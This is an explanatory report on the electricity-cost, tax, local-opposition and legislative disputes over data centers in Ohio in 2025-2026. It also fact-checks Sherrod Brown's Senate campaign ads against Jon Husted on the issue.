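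Data centers could add thousands of dollars to a business's bills much sooner than to a household's. In 2026/27 they add about $54 a year for every kilowatt that a customer needs at peak, so a restaurant or small shop that needs 40 kilowatts pays nearly $2,200 more. A household would pay $2,000 in capacity charges because of data centers by 2029 only if it needed about 9.5 kilowatts at peak, more than three times the amount in the example. The advertisement was right that data centers raised bills, but it overstated the amount for ordinary households. Husted also had little influence over the price, which is set across 13 states.

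### Whether data centers can lower bills

The industry's supporters argue that large customers can reduce everyone else's costs. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, because a power line costs about the same to maintain whether it is full or half empty. If a data center uses spare capacity on existing lines and pays its share, other customers pay less.

Data centers can in principle lower other customers' bills by sharing the cost of the transmission system, but the saving in Ohio looks small next to the capacity charge. PJM's forecast for 2025/26 included 7,927 megawatts of data centers, about 8 percent of average demand on its grid in the first half of 2026. If the transmission system would have cost the same without them, other customers would have paid about $1.80 more per megawatt-hour for it, or $1.65 a month for an average household. The same household paid about $10 a month in capacity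 charges because of data centers. The $1.65 also overstates the saving, because utilities built some of the lines for data centers.

The argument is stronger in states where utilities own their power plants, because a new customer there can share the fixed cost of the plants as well as the wires. Ohio's utilities buy power at the market price, which rises with demand.

### Making data centers pay

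AEP Ohio wanted protection from data centers that reserve more power than they use. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), the state's utility regulator, approved special terms for data centers under a settlement that the Consumers' Counsel supported (PUCO, 2025). The commission later rejected objections to the terms, citing 30,000 megawatts of possible data center demand, according to News From The States.

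The terms apply to new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts and to existing ones that expand by more than that. Vorys and JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* set out the main requirements:

- A data center must pay for up to 85 percent of the capacity in its contract even if it uses less. The previous minimum was 65 percent.
- It has up to four years to build up to full use, and must then stay for at least eight more.
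- If it leaves early, it owes an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges.
- Unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must put up collateral.

A company that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses only 50 would have to pay for 85 once the full minimum applies. This protects other customers if AEP builds lines for a data center that turns out smaller than planned. It does not address the capacity price, the largest cost that anyone has traced to data centers. The terms apply only in AEP Ohio's territory and exclude existing data centers that do not expand.

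In April 2026, PUCO let AEP Ohio set a minimum monthly charge for new data centers and collect $11 million more in distribution revenue, far less than the $97 million it had requested (WYSU, *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes*, 2026). In August, PUCO ordered data centers to notify AEP Ohio before they increase their electricity use, which it said would protect other customers from the data centers' effect on energy prices (The Times Leader, *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase*, 2026).

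That month five data center companies also gave money to AEP Ohio's program for customers who struggle to pay their bills. *Data centers donate to AEP Ohio bills fund* (Donaldson, 2026) reports a total of $18 million, while *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) reports $8.4 million, enough to help about 21,000 people. The fund helps some of the poorest customers but does not change anyone's rates.

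On-site power could do more, because a data center that makes all its own electricity and has no grid connection adds nothing to PJM's peak demand. But most on-site plants would burn natural gas, like the one planned in Pike County in southern Ohio, so they would compete for gas and scarce turbines with plants that would supply the public grid. If a data center keeps a grid connection as a backup, PJM may still have to reserve capacity for it unless the owner agrees to cut its use when power is short.

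In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from the costs of their data centers. Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act had a similar aim. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep their promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts.

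Ohio cannot change PJM's auction on its own, but it can influence how some of the costs are divided among customers in the state. On 23 June 2026, Ohio House Democrats (2026) asked Governor DeWine to work with PUCO on a statewide rate class for large data centers. A rate class is a group of customers who pay the same rates, based on what it costs to serve them. The proposed class would extend separate treatment of data centers beyond AEP's territory.

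The Democrats were in a hurry because PJM was planning to buy extra power to cover its shortage. They warned that all Ohioans would pay for it unless the state had a separate rate class for data centers and could assign the cost to them. PJM had said it would divide the cost according to each state's preferences, which supports their argument. They also argued that DeWine did not need to wait for the legislature because PUCO already had the authority to create the class. By August, PUCO was describing separate rate classes for data centers as part of its own work.

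A rate class would not undo the capacity prices that PJM has already set through May 2029. PJM plans to hold the auction for the following year in December 2026. In November the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay that auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars more than necessary.

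## Local fights over data centers in Ohio, 2025 to October 2026

Ohioans who turned against data centers filled council meetings in 2025 and 2026. They complained about secret negotiations, lost farmland, noise, water and air pollution at least as much as about rising electricity bills. They delayed some projects but rarely stopped one, often because officials had already made the important decisions by the time the public found out. Some opponents then began working on a statewide ban.

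The opposition grew quickly. Signal Ohio reported that the first moratorium, a temporary ban on new data centers, came in September 2025. Gene Krebs, a former Republican legislator from rural Preble County, told the site he had never seen people there "so universally upset". By March 2026, at least 18 communities had passed or considered a moratorium, Axios reported. In an April poll by Bowling Green State University, about three in five Ohioans viewed a data center in their hometown unfavorably.

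### Google's project near Lima

Google is building a $500 million data center on 373 acres of former farmland in American Township, about seven miles from Lima. Signal Ohio used public records to show how much the company had arranged before identifying itself.

Bistrozzi LLC, a Delaware company formed in 2022, was a front for Google. In April 2025 Allen County set up a 75 percent property-tax abatement for the company's data center site. In May the county commissioners signed a three-year nondisclosure agreement covering private details of the project, which the public knew only as "Project BOSC". Bistrozzi began buying the land in August, for about $45 million in all. In September the city of Lima agreed to sell the data center 5 to 10 million gallons of water a day for 20 years. Google identified itself in March 2026.

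One of the few decisions left was an air permit for 115 gas-fired backup generators. Residents packed the hearing that month, and only two of the 325 written comments supported the project. The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency granted the permit in late May. The agency said it judged applications against federal air quality standards, which meant that objections alone could not block a permit that met them. It said worries about local asthma and cancer rates were a matter for health departments.

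During construction, neighbors also complained of clouds of dust and sudden drops in the pressure of their well water. In a flier, Google apologized for the disruption and explained that builders sometimes pump out groundwater to keep a site dry. The state agency asked the company to contain the dust.

Google promised the local school district $250,000 a year for 15 years and said its investment included $50 million for roads, water systems and other public works. It expects the project to create at least 1,000 construction jobs and aims to finish in 2028, according to WLIO's *Google details $500M Lima data center, promises jobs and community investment*. None of the residents Signal Ohio interviewed thought they could stop the project.

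Matt Huffman, the Republican speaker of the Ohio House, lives a few miles from the site. He wanted to regulate data centers statewide but avoided taking a position on this one. In 2022 he had asked state regulators to reject a large solar farm in the same county, arguing that local officials knew best what their communities needed. Local officials in American Township supported the data center, though most residents who spoke up did not.

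### Power plants in Millersport and the Columbus suburbs

In Millersport, a lakeside village east of Columbus, residents had largely accepted that Vantage Data Centers of Denver would build its $2.1 billion data center on 500 acres of former farmland, but they fought the power plant that would supply it. Advanced Power, a Boston developer, wants to install 40 gas turbines, 132 diesel generators and a large battery system, according to Signal Ohio. The plant could produce up to 1,300 megawatts (Farm and Dairy's *OPSB schedules local hearings for 2 proposed natural gas plants*), enough for as many as a million homes, and all of the power would go to Vantage.

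Oil and Gas Watch, which tracks such projects, estimated that the plant would emit 6.6 million tons of carbon dioxide and 1,600 tons of other air pollutants a year. At a hearing on 17 August 2026, Lorrie Hoover accused the AI and gas industries of turning Buckeye Lake into their "exhaust pipe". Other speakers objected to the plant being so close to schools and playgrounds, and to the tax breaks. The state has granted Vantage a 50 percent sales-tax exemption, which state officials estimate is worth at least $83 million.

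The decision belonged to the Ohio Power Siting Board, the state body that approves large power plants, and not to the village. The board had to judge whether the plant served the "public interest, convenience and necessity". A new law meant to speed up such cases gave it 195 days, so its decision was due by 26 November, after the election.

On-site power can keep capacity prices lower for ratepayers across the region, but it exposes nearby residents to pollution, and they benefit no more from the lower prices than anyone else. Developers have applied to build eight on-site gas plants in Ohio since the start of 2025, nearly all for new data centers.

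Residents of Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, faced the same division of powers. Amazon used a fast-track state process to get approval for 228 fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it, beside an elementary school. The city and residents have fought the project. In *The Power Plant Next Door*, written for the advocacy group Innovation Ohio, Goodnight (2026) reports that the city never voted on the fuel cells and argues that a community approving a data center may not realize that a power plant can follow without its consent.

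Data centers had also become an election issue in the suburbs. Gearino (2026) reported in October, in *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race*, that the subject had barely registered with candidates a year earlier. Since then, a proposal for a large data center had upended politics in one Republican-leaning suburb of Columbus, the sort of place where Husted could not lose many votes and still win.

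### The Ashville referendum

The most important court case arose in Ashville, a village of about 4,500 people south of Columbus. The developer EdgeConneX wants to build two single-story data centers and a gas power plant on 195 acres there.

Ashville's village council passed a 180-day moratorium at a meeting full of residents in red shirts and "No Data Center" buttons, who were worried about the environment and the strain on local infrastructure (Scioto Post's *Ashville Council Approves 180-Day Moratorium as Data Center Opposition Grows*). The council also voted four to two against annexing about 400 more acres of farmland for the project (Scioto Post's *Ashville Council Rejects Data Center Annexation, Emphasizes Regional Cooperation*). But in April 2026 it approved an outline agreement with EdgeConneX and exempted the project from the moratorium.

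Residents can usually demand a referendum on a village resolution. They have 30 days to collect signatures equal to 10 percent of the number of people who voted in the last election for governor. In Ashville that was about 142 signatures, Scioto Post calculated. However, a council can declare a resolution an emergency, which puts it into effect at once and rules out a referendum, and Ashville's council had done so. Opponents collected enough signatures anyway, and in June the village's fiscal officer refused to send their petition to the county board of elections.

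Laura McNamara-Smith, one of the organizers, asked the Ohio Supreme Court to intervene, and on 7 August it ordered the village to hand over the petition. The council had given two reasons for the emergency: preserving "public peace, health, and safety" and avoiding delay. According to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026), the court rejected the first because it merely repeated the wording of the law, and the second because the council never said why waiting 30 days would hold up the project.

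Ohioans can vote to overturn a council's legislative acts, which set policy, but not its administrative acts, which carry out existing policy. The court left the county board of elections to decide which kind the agreement was. The board voted unanimously to put the agreement on the November ballot, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026).

The ruling requires every council in Ohio to give specific reasons if it wants to fast-track a data center, Sivaraman (2026) reported. Councils can still approve data centers in the ordinary way, and opponents then have to gather enough signatures to force a vote and win it.

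### Adams County and the limits of moratoriums

Residents of Adams County, on the Ohio River, organized against a data center while it was still a proposal. News emerged in February 2026 that a developer wanted to build it near the village of Manchester, according to Food & Water Watch's *Inside the Fight to Stop a Data Center in Ohio* (2026). The site is the former J.M. Stuart coal plant. A customer had asked the local utility for power there, starting at about 100 megawatts (Hoodline's *Adams County Locals Take Big Swing at Monster Data Center Power Grab* (2026)). Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns against data centers, said regulatory filings showed the project would use 31 times as much energy as the county.

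Sprigg Township passed a 12-month moratorium on data centers in late February (Food & Water Watch's *Sprigg Township, OH Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). In early March, Monroe Township unanimously passed a moratorium that also covered small nuclear reactors (Food & Water Watch's *Monroe Township, OH Unanimously Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). In October, Nikki Gerber, who runs an outdoor tourism business in the county, was still campaigning against the data center because of its possible effects on air, water and wildlife.

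Residents organized against the project at the Stuart site even though it is old industrial land, which people on both sides often suggest as the best place for data centers. Better locations alone would probably not end the disputes.

A moratorium gives a township time but does not settle what developers may build, and some have been ineffective or challenged in court. Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, approved data center permits after its moratorium took effect, according to WYSU (2026). Lordstown, in the northeast, blocked a data center and ended up in a legal battle with the developer. Another developer, K-Nova, sued the village of Commercial Point over an 18-month moratorium (Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*). K-Nova argues that the village has no right to freeze its application and must process and vote on it.

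Zoning rules, which govern how owners may use land, can last longer than a moratorium. Vienna Township in northeast Ohio used its moratorium to consider permanent limits on data centers' noise and power use. But new zoning rules generally apply only to later proposals, so they would not have helped the people of American Township by the time Google disclosed its involvement.

### From local bans to a statewide petition

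Some opponents wanted a measure that a council could not easily undo. Many Ohio cities and villages have a charter, which works like a local constitution, and residents can petition for a vote to amend it. Townships have no municipal charters, so residents in much of rural Ohio cannot use this method.

Trenton, a city of about 15,000 in southwest Ohio, agreed in spring 2024 to sell land for a nearly one-million-square-foot Amazon data center. Most residents found out only after the sale closed in fall 2025, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026). They petitioned for a charter amendment banning data centers, but the city council said they needed 820 signatures and had too few. The Ohio Supreme Court sided with the residents (Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*) and ordered a vote within 120 days of the city certifying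 the petition. Amazon's data center was under construction by then.

In fall 2026, a volunteer network called Conserve Ohio proposed charter amendments in ten communities that would permanently ban large data centers. The network began around Mt. Orab, a village of 4,300 people east of Cincinnati, where a data center developer had bought about 1,000 acres. Nick Owens, a lawyer and lifelong Republican, tried to find out what the company was planning and kept running into nondisclosure agreements. He joined another lawyer and a real estate agent, and they recruited volunteers in nearly all of Ohio's 88 counties, according to WNYC's *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center battle* (2026). Ohio voters approved every local measure against data centers in November.

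The network's larger aim is to amend the state constitution to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the demand of 20,000 homes. Adams County residents filed the proposal in March 2026 (WYSU's *Group proposes constitutional amendment to ban huge AI data centers in Ohio* (2026)). Meta's New Albany campus already has about 25 times the capacity of the proposed limit, so the amendment would rule out almost any new project of the kind large technology companies are building.

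Supporters of a statewide ban needed more than 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of the state's counties by 1 July to put it on the 2026 ballot. They did not qualify and are now aiming for 2027. The ban would apply in townships as well as cities, and developers could not get around it by negotiating with a friendly council. It would also stop projects in places that want them, such as Pike County.

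### OpenAI's campus in Pike County

The largest data center project in Ohio has met less resistance than any other major one. It is at Piketon, in southern Ohio, on and around the site of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant. The federal government enriched uranium at the plant from the 1950s until 2001, much of that time for nuclear weapons, and workers are still cleaning up hazardous waste there.

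In March 2026 federal agencies announced a data center and a $33.3 billion gas power plant at the site (WYSU's *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio* (2026)). The developer is SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Most of the plant's funding comes from a trade deal in which Japan agreed to finance U.S. projects in return for lower tariffs.

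SB Energy plans to open the first 2,000 megawatts of the power plant by the end of 2028 and eventually expand it to 10,000, more than any gas plant now operating in the country. The data center would start at 800 megawatts and grow to 10,000, according to Matter News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*. At full size, it would have about two and a half times the capacity that Amazon, Google, Meta and QTS now operate in all of Ohio. News reports that give the size as 8 gigawatts count only the power for the computers, not for cooling and other equipment. SB Energy also plans to spend $4.2 billion on transmission lines (SiliconANGLE).

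#### The lease and Nvidia's guarantee

OpenAI confirmed on 17 August, the day of the Millersport hearing, that it would be the tenant. The NRSC's memo is dated the next day. SB Energy will build and own the data center, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Nvidia, which makes the most widely used AI chips, will be the only chip supplier and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

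The guarantee exists because SB Energy has to spend enormous sums before it collects most of the rent, and its tenant, OpenAI, still loses money. If OpenAI became insolvent and defaulted, SB Energy could be left with a half-empty campus. Nvidia's guarantee moves part of that risk to a much richer company, which makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow.

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI left and SB Energy could neither find another tenant nor then sell the site for what it was worth. Nvidia would pay the difference, up to $105 billion. The guarantee covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and the buildings must be ready for use, which Nvidia expects from 2028 (Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI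 infrastructure deal*). Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*).

Critics see the deal as circular because Nvidia is supporting a customer so that it can fill a building with Nvidia's chips. "They're basically all bankrolling each other," Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, said in July, when the deal was still under negotiation. The guarantee will cost Nvidia nothing if demand for AI grows as fast as the companies expect. If it doesn't, OpenAI could become less able to pay as the site loses value, and Nvidia would probably be selling fewer chips at the same time.

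The guarantee protects SB Energy and its lenders but does nothing directly for Pike County. County commissioner Tony Montgomery said he had asked what would happen to the buildings if the project stopped being viable in 5 or 10 years. "We're trying to address that," he said. He thought the jobs and investment outweighed the risk.

#### Why few people objected

More than 100 residents came to SB Energy's first open house, in a YMCA gymnasium on 30 July. Some opposed the project, and one couple living beside the site had refused to sell their home, but there was no organized campaign. Gina Doyle, a retired healthcare worker who opposes the project, told Inside Climate News that almost no one else in the community spoke out. Nearly everyone had worked at the uranium plant or was close to someone who had, and they wanted new jobs on the site.

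Pike County is among the poorest in Ohio and has one of the highest unemployment rates. The companies have promised 35,000 jobs through 2032 and $120 million in community investment, according to The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026). Those are construction jobs, and the county has only about 27,000 people, so most of the workers would have to come from elsewhere. SoftBank expects 2,500 permanent jobs, still a very large number for the area.

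The contrast with Lima suggests that local economic conditions affect people's response to a data center at least as much as its size does. Pike County residents also knew about the plan early, and the site had been industrial for seventy years. As of July, SB Energy still needed the Power Siting Board's approval for the gas plant.

### Who joined the opposition, and why construction unions did not

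The campaign brought together people who agree on little else. Three people told Signal Ohio's political reporters about the same Ashville meeting in August, and all expected it to be lively. They were Cathy Cowan Becker of the environmental group Save Ohio Parks, conservative "election integrity" activist Marcell Strbich, and Stephanie Stock, who lobbies against vaccine requirements.

They could work together because each had its own reason to oppose data centers. Environmental groups want to prevent new gas plants and their emissions. Conservatives can object to tax breaks for a few favored companies, or to officials who sign secret agreements and threaten to take private land for roads. Many local opponents want to keep the countryside they moved there for. A ban satisfies all of them, while a compromise such as cleaner power would satisfy only some.

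Apart from business, construction unions were the main organized supporters of the projects. Leaders of unions for electricians, plumbers, carpenters, equipment operators and others spoke in favor of the gas plant at the Millersport hearing. They said big projects in Ohio let members earn good wages without traveling to other states. Dorsey Hager, who heads the building trades council in central Ohio, also argued that new data centers should bring their own power supply, as the one tied to this plant would.

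The developers' own job estimates explain much of the disagreement:

| Project | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Google data center near Lima | at least 1,000 | not given |
| Vantage data center, Millersport | 2,500 | at least 50 |
| Gas plant, Millersport | about 6,600 over three years | 20 |
| Gas plant, Pike County | about 5,400 | 110 |
| Entire Pike County project | 35,000 | 2,500 |

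The two Millersport projects would create about 130 construction jobs for every permanent one. That suits electricians, who move to a new site when a job ends, and a series of data centers can keep a union's members busy for years. Once the construction workers leave, residents would live next to a power plant with 20 employees. Most of the union speakers in Millersport came from Columbus or its suburbs, and the locals groaned at them as outsiders.

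Some nearby workers agreed with the unions. A 25-year-old security supervisor at the Vantage site told the hearing that he understood why no one liked data centers, but that retail jobs did not pay enough for people his age to buy a house. At a hearing on another gas plant, in Wood County, only two of the 11 speakers supported the plant, one of them from an equipment operators' union (BG Independent News). Unions usually back Democrats, so Brown could not campaign against data centers without upsetting an ally.

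### The legislature's select committee and House Bill 646

The legislature first planned to study the problem. House Bill 646, sponsored by Republican representatives Gary Click and Kellie Deeter, would have created a commission to look at farmland, noise, water, energy and national security. The House passed it 97–0 on 18 March 2026 (Ohio Township Association's *House Bill 646* (2026)). The two chambers then formed a joint select committee, which made the commission largely unnecessary.

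The committee heard from companies, experts and residents. *Inside Ohio's Revolt Against Data Centers* (Gearino, 2026) reports that the committee's session on 1 June lasted four hours, with applause and flashes of anger. Gerber, the tourism guide from Adams County, testified.

On 9 June senators replaced the text of House Bill 646 with nearly 50 pages of regulations, which they hoped to pass within 48 hours (Donaldson (2026), in *Ohio lawmakers introduce, may advance data center bill within 48 hours*). Besides cutting the tax breaks for future projects, the new version would have:

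- required a separate rate class for data centers across the state, as House Democrats wanted;
- made data centers use closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water repeatedly;
- required them to build their own power plants or sign long-term contracts for electricity.

The electricity requirement resembled what PJM's market monitor had recommended. It was weaker, though, because a data center could meet it by contracting with an existing plant, which adds no supply.

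The bill did very little about secrecy, perhaps the most common complaint in Lima, Mt. Orab and Trenton. It only restated existing law, under which nondisclosure agreements do not override public records law. Senator Brian Chavez, the Republican who presented the bill, said legislators wanted timely disclosure without inhibiting development, according to WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers take up sweeping data center regulations bill* (2026).

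The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed the bill for a different reason. It warned in *Rushed HB 646 is 'Opposite of Customer Protection'* (2026) that the bill's method of setting electricity rates could shift costs onto other customers over time.

The bill finally failed over taxes. Huffman said many House Republicans did not want to give multibillion-dollar companies any tax exemption, especially when many were coming to Ohio anyway (Trau (2026), in *Lawmakers fail to reach data center deal*). They would not vote for a bill that kept half of the existing exemption. On 10 June the Senate sent the bill back to committee. The House Republicans' opposition therefore left the full exemption in state law, with only Governor DeWine's temporary pause preventing new awards. A separate bill from Democrat Tristan Rader would make the pause permanent. It had ten co-sponsors, only one of them a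 Republican (Columbus Free Press), and also did not pass before the summer recess.

The recess lasted 19 weeks, apart from one session to pass a gas-tax holiday. In *Lame duck is an opportunity for legislators to act on data centers* (2026), Molly Bryden of Policy Matters Ohio accused legislators of having "pantomimed legislative activity." That is a little harsh, since the June bill was detailed and came close to a vote. Still, the legislature had passed no new rules for data centers when Ohioans voted in November.

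After the election, Huffman called House Bill 646 "a good bill" that needed fine-tuning, according to The Highland County Press' *Will Ohio lawmakers pass data center legislation during lame duck?*. In late November, legislators were still debating whether to end the incentives (Payne, 2026, *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers*). Any bill they don't pass by the end of December will expire with the session, and its supporters will have to start again in January.

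## Brown's advertisements and Husted's answers, July to mid-August 2026

In early July 2026, about four weeks after the legislature gave up on House Bill 646, Brown began running television ads that attacked Husted over data centers. Brown was right that Husted had promoted the industry for years, but he also blamed Husted for tax deals and approvals that were mostly other people's decisions. Husted responded with a bill in Congress that would have required states only to consider making data centers pay for their power. By the end of July, Husted also opposed the tax exemption he had long supported, which left few differences between the two candidates' policies on data centers.

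### Why Brown waited until July

Democrats had mostly avoided the subject because construction unions support data centers, according to Signal Ohio's *He's trying to win this election*. Dorsey Hager, who leads the building trades council in central Ohio, estimated in May that data centers provided at least 40 percent of its members' work hours, Sivaraman reported. Those members could easily see an attack on data centers as an attack on their jobs, and Brown had built his career on support from organized labor.

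But the construction unions were no longer reliable allies of the Democrats. The Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council endorsed Brown in March, and the Cleveland Building Trades Council endorsed Husted. ACT Ohio, a political organization for the state's building trades, stayed neutral in the Senate race and endorsed Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati who once wrote speeches for a Democratic governor, told Signal Ohio that many Ohio unions were "fair-weather fans of Democrats" and not very influential. He thought Brown had decided to put winning the election first.

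By July Brown also had more votes to gain from the issue. The public had learned in May how much the sales-tax exemption was costing, and in June the legislature had failed to change it. A Bowling Green State University poll found 71 percent of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers. In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, half of Republicans and two thirds of Democrats said they would oppose a data center in their community. Brown needed Republican votes in a state that Trump had won by 11 points, and few other issues gave a Democrat as good a chance of winning them.

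In late June, Brown told Spectrum News that Ohio should end the tax breaks, and his first ad on data centers followed about two weeks later. The race was then roughly tied in an average of recent polls, according to a panel discussion in WOSU Public Media's *Ad targets Husted on data center support* (2026). The program's host called the ad "slightly risky" because it could win rural votes but put off construction workers.

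Brian Rothenberg, a Democratic strategist on the panel, thought the unions could gain from stricter rules. He argued that voters would ban data centers through a ballot measure in 2027 unless politicians made the centers pay their share and gave local people a say. Union leaders who wanted the work to continue therefore had good reason to prefer Brown's conditions. Brown did not make this argument in his statement to Signal Ohio, which did not mention the unions' case about jobs. In August, Sivaraman still described Brown as having strong support from construction unions, so the ads had apparently not weakened it much.

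### "The face of data centers in Ohio"

Brown's first data center ad was out by 7 July, when the advertising tracker AdImpact posted about it. The Highland County Press' *Ohio US Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* links to that post. Cama (2026) reports in *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* that the ad first aired on television that week.

The ad's narrator says of Husted, "He's been called the face of data centers in Ohio." The ad accuses him of aggressively recruiting data centers for years, cutting "sweetheart tax deals" and speeding up approvals "while ordinary residents watched their electricity bills explode". It includes a clip, apparently from an interview, in which someone introduces Husted as having a lot of experience with data centers. The narrator ends by asking who Husted is really working for. Brown does not explain in the ad what he would do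 instead.

WVXU attributes Husted's title to "his opposition", so Brown's campaign may well have invented it, even though "He's been called" suggests that it came from someone else.

The claim about recruiting is the most accurate. As lieutenant governor, Husted helped announce more than $22 billion of data center projects, and TPM's *The Ohio Republican Begging the Senate to Help Him* (2026) reports that he also led ribbon-cutting ceremonies. WCPO also judged Brown's ads accurate in saying that Husted helped bring data centers to Ohio. Husted would have had difficulty denying this because his own campaign had presented him as a leader in attracting large projects.

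The "sweetheart tax deals" were real, but Kasich's administration signed the most important ones before Husted became lieutenant governor. Husted served in the administration that continued the policy, and he defended it, which supports a weaker charge than the one in the ad.

There is little public evidence that he sped up approvals. Sivaraman's account of his record gives no example, and local councils and state agencies decided most of the disputed cases.

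The average Ohio electricity bill grew by more than 53 percent between June 2021 and June 2026, according to data from Heatmap and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Sivaraman cites. But data centers did not clearly push bills up until the first high capacity price in June 2025, five months after Husted left state government. The word "while" suggests a link between the increase and his time in office without directly claiming that he caused it.

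### "He force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities"

Brown released two more ads around 19 July. One again attacked Husted's support for tax breaks, and the other was about electricity costs. *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026) reported both on 20 July.

The attack ad is probably the one WCPO quotes as saying "Husted is a chief reason Ohio has so many of those centers" and that he "force-fed" them. It goes further than the first ad, which said Husted recruited data centers, by blaming him for how many the state has.

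Husted's promotion may have helped win some projects, but "a chief reason" is hard to defend. Ohio's power, land and fiber-optic connections probably mattered more. If one politician deserves most of the credit or blame, it is arguably Kasich rather than Husted.

"Force-fed" describes how many residents felt in places such as Trenton and American Township. But local officials made the data center deals there, and Husted had no power to make a township or city accept one.

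Brown's count of the data centers also varied. On social media he blamed Husted's tax breaks for filling Ohio with 226 of them. In August he told the Statehouse News Bureau that Husted was the "point man for these 230 or 240 new data centers", according to WYSU, and he told WCPO there were 200. These figures are close to published totals, but those include planned sites and sites that opened before 2019, so Husted cannot have brought all of them.

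Brown's supporters also ran ads that cited the $2.5 billion in tax breaks and claimed that bills had risen by "thousands of dollars". Brown used nearly the same words in his statement to Signal Ohio, accusing Husted of "forcing Ohioans to pay thousands more". The tax figure is fair, but an increase of thousands of dollars is far too high for an ordinary household.

### The promise to make data centers pay

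In the ad about electricity, Brown promised to make data centers pay the full cost of the power they use. It was the only one of his July ads about data centers that proposed a policy. A reporter had posted it on X by the evening of 19 July, according to the link in The Highland County Press.

A US senator would find the promise hard to keep. David Klaus, a consultant who worked at the Department of Energy under three Democratic administrations, told Sivaraman that state commissions such as PUCO set most of the charges that utilities collect from customers. Congress has more influence over PJM's wholesale market, which federal regulators oversee. A serious attempt to make data centers pay in full would have to change how PJM buys capacity, but Sivaraman's account of Brown's positions includes no such proposal.

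### The Wood County ad

Brown made another ad for northwest Ohio. It is unclear when it first aired, but Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) quoted it the day after the election. In the ad, Brown said that one of the world's largest data centers was being built in Wood County and asked why the company had chosen northwest Ohio. He answered that Husted "gave away $2.5 billion" to out-of-state corporations and billionaires.

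He probably meant Meta's project near Bowling Green, the county seat. If so, the explanation is wrong, because Meta's tax agreement covers the whole state and gives the company no particular reason to choose Wood County. The $2.5 billion also covers only the years up to 2024, so a data center still under construction in 2026 could have received only a small part of it.

The ad made a statewide tax policy feel local. Someone in Bowling Green might not care about a data center in New Albany, more than a hundred miles away, but would probably have an opinion about one nearby.

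### What the ads cost

Brown had spent $2.4 million in total on data center ads by about the end of August, according to MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers*, which used AdImpact's data. On 19 August, Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) had already put his spending at "millions of dollars", so he had probably spent around $2 million by the middle of the month.

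AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) counted $7.6 million of broadcast advertising about data centers nationwide, for a little over 15,000 airings. Brown's spending would be almost a third of that total. At the national average of about $500 per airing, it would have paid for some 4,700 airings, though Ohio prices may have differed.

NPR's analysis of AdImpact data, published by MPR News, puts the national total much higher, at more than $45 million from January to August. NPR counted every ad that mentioned data centers, including ads mainly about something else. Most of the money went to races for governor and only about $5.3 million to Senate races, so Ohio was unusual even on this broader measure.

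Brown's $2.4 million was less than half a percent of the $500 million or more that all sides eventually spent on advertising in the Ohio race. Most of that spending came later, so Brown's summer ads faced less competition for viewers' attention. They also attracted a lot of free news coverage. But an Ohioan who watched television through the fall would have seen far more advertising about other subjects.

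As of early September, Husted was not running any ads about data centers, MPR News reported. In August he released an ad that called Brown "Senator" and said Brown had been in Washington for 32 years. Signal Ohio wrote that the ad could make some viewers think Brown was the incumbent. It may have helped Husted with voters who wanted a change, but it did not answer Brown's claims about data centers.

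### What Brown proposed, and why neither candidate backed a halt

Brown's four main proposals were that Ohio end the tax breaks, data centers pay for their electricity, companies treat and reuse their cooling water, and local people decide whether to allow a project. At a stop in Ironton on 11 July, he said approval should be "a local decision with everyone knowing what is at stake". He was criticizing the secret negotiations that had angered residents across the state, but he did not say whether he would ban nondisclosure agreements.

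State and local governments make most of these decisions. Brown could campaign to end Ohio's sales-tax exemption, but he would have no vote on it as a senator. He did not specify any environmental rules for data centers when Sivaraman asked about his positions.

Neither Brown nor Husted called for a moratorium on data center construction. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, had announced one earlier in the year, according to The Times Leader. Both major candidates for governor of Ohio went further than the Senate candidates. Amy Acton, the Democrat, supported a moratorium unless data centers met conditions on cost, union labor, openness and the environment. Ramaswamy said in August that he would halt new projects until legislators required data centers to give nearby residents free electricity. Don Kissick, the Libertarian, also wanted a moratorium.

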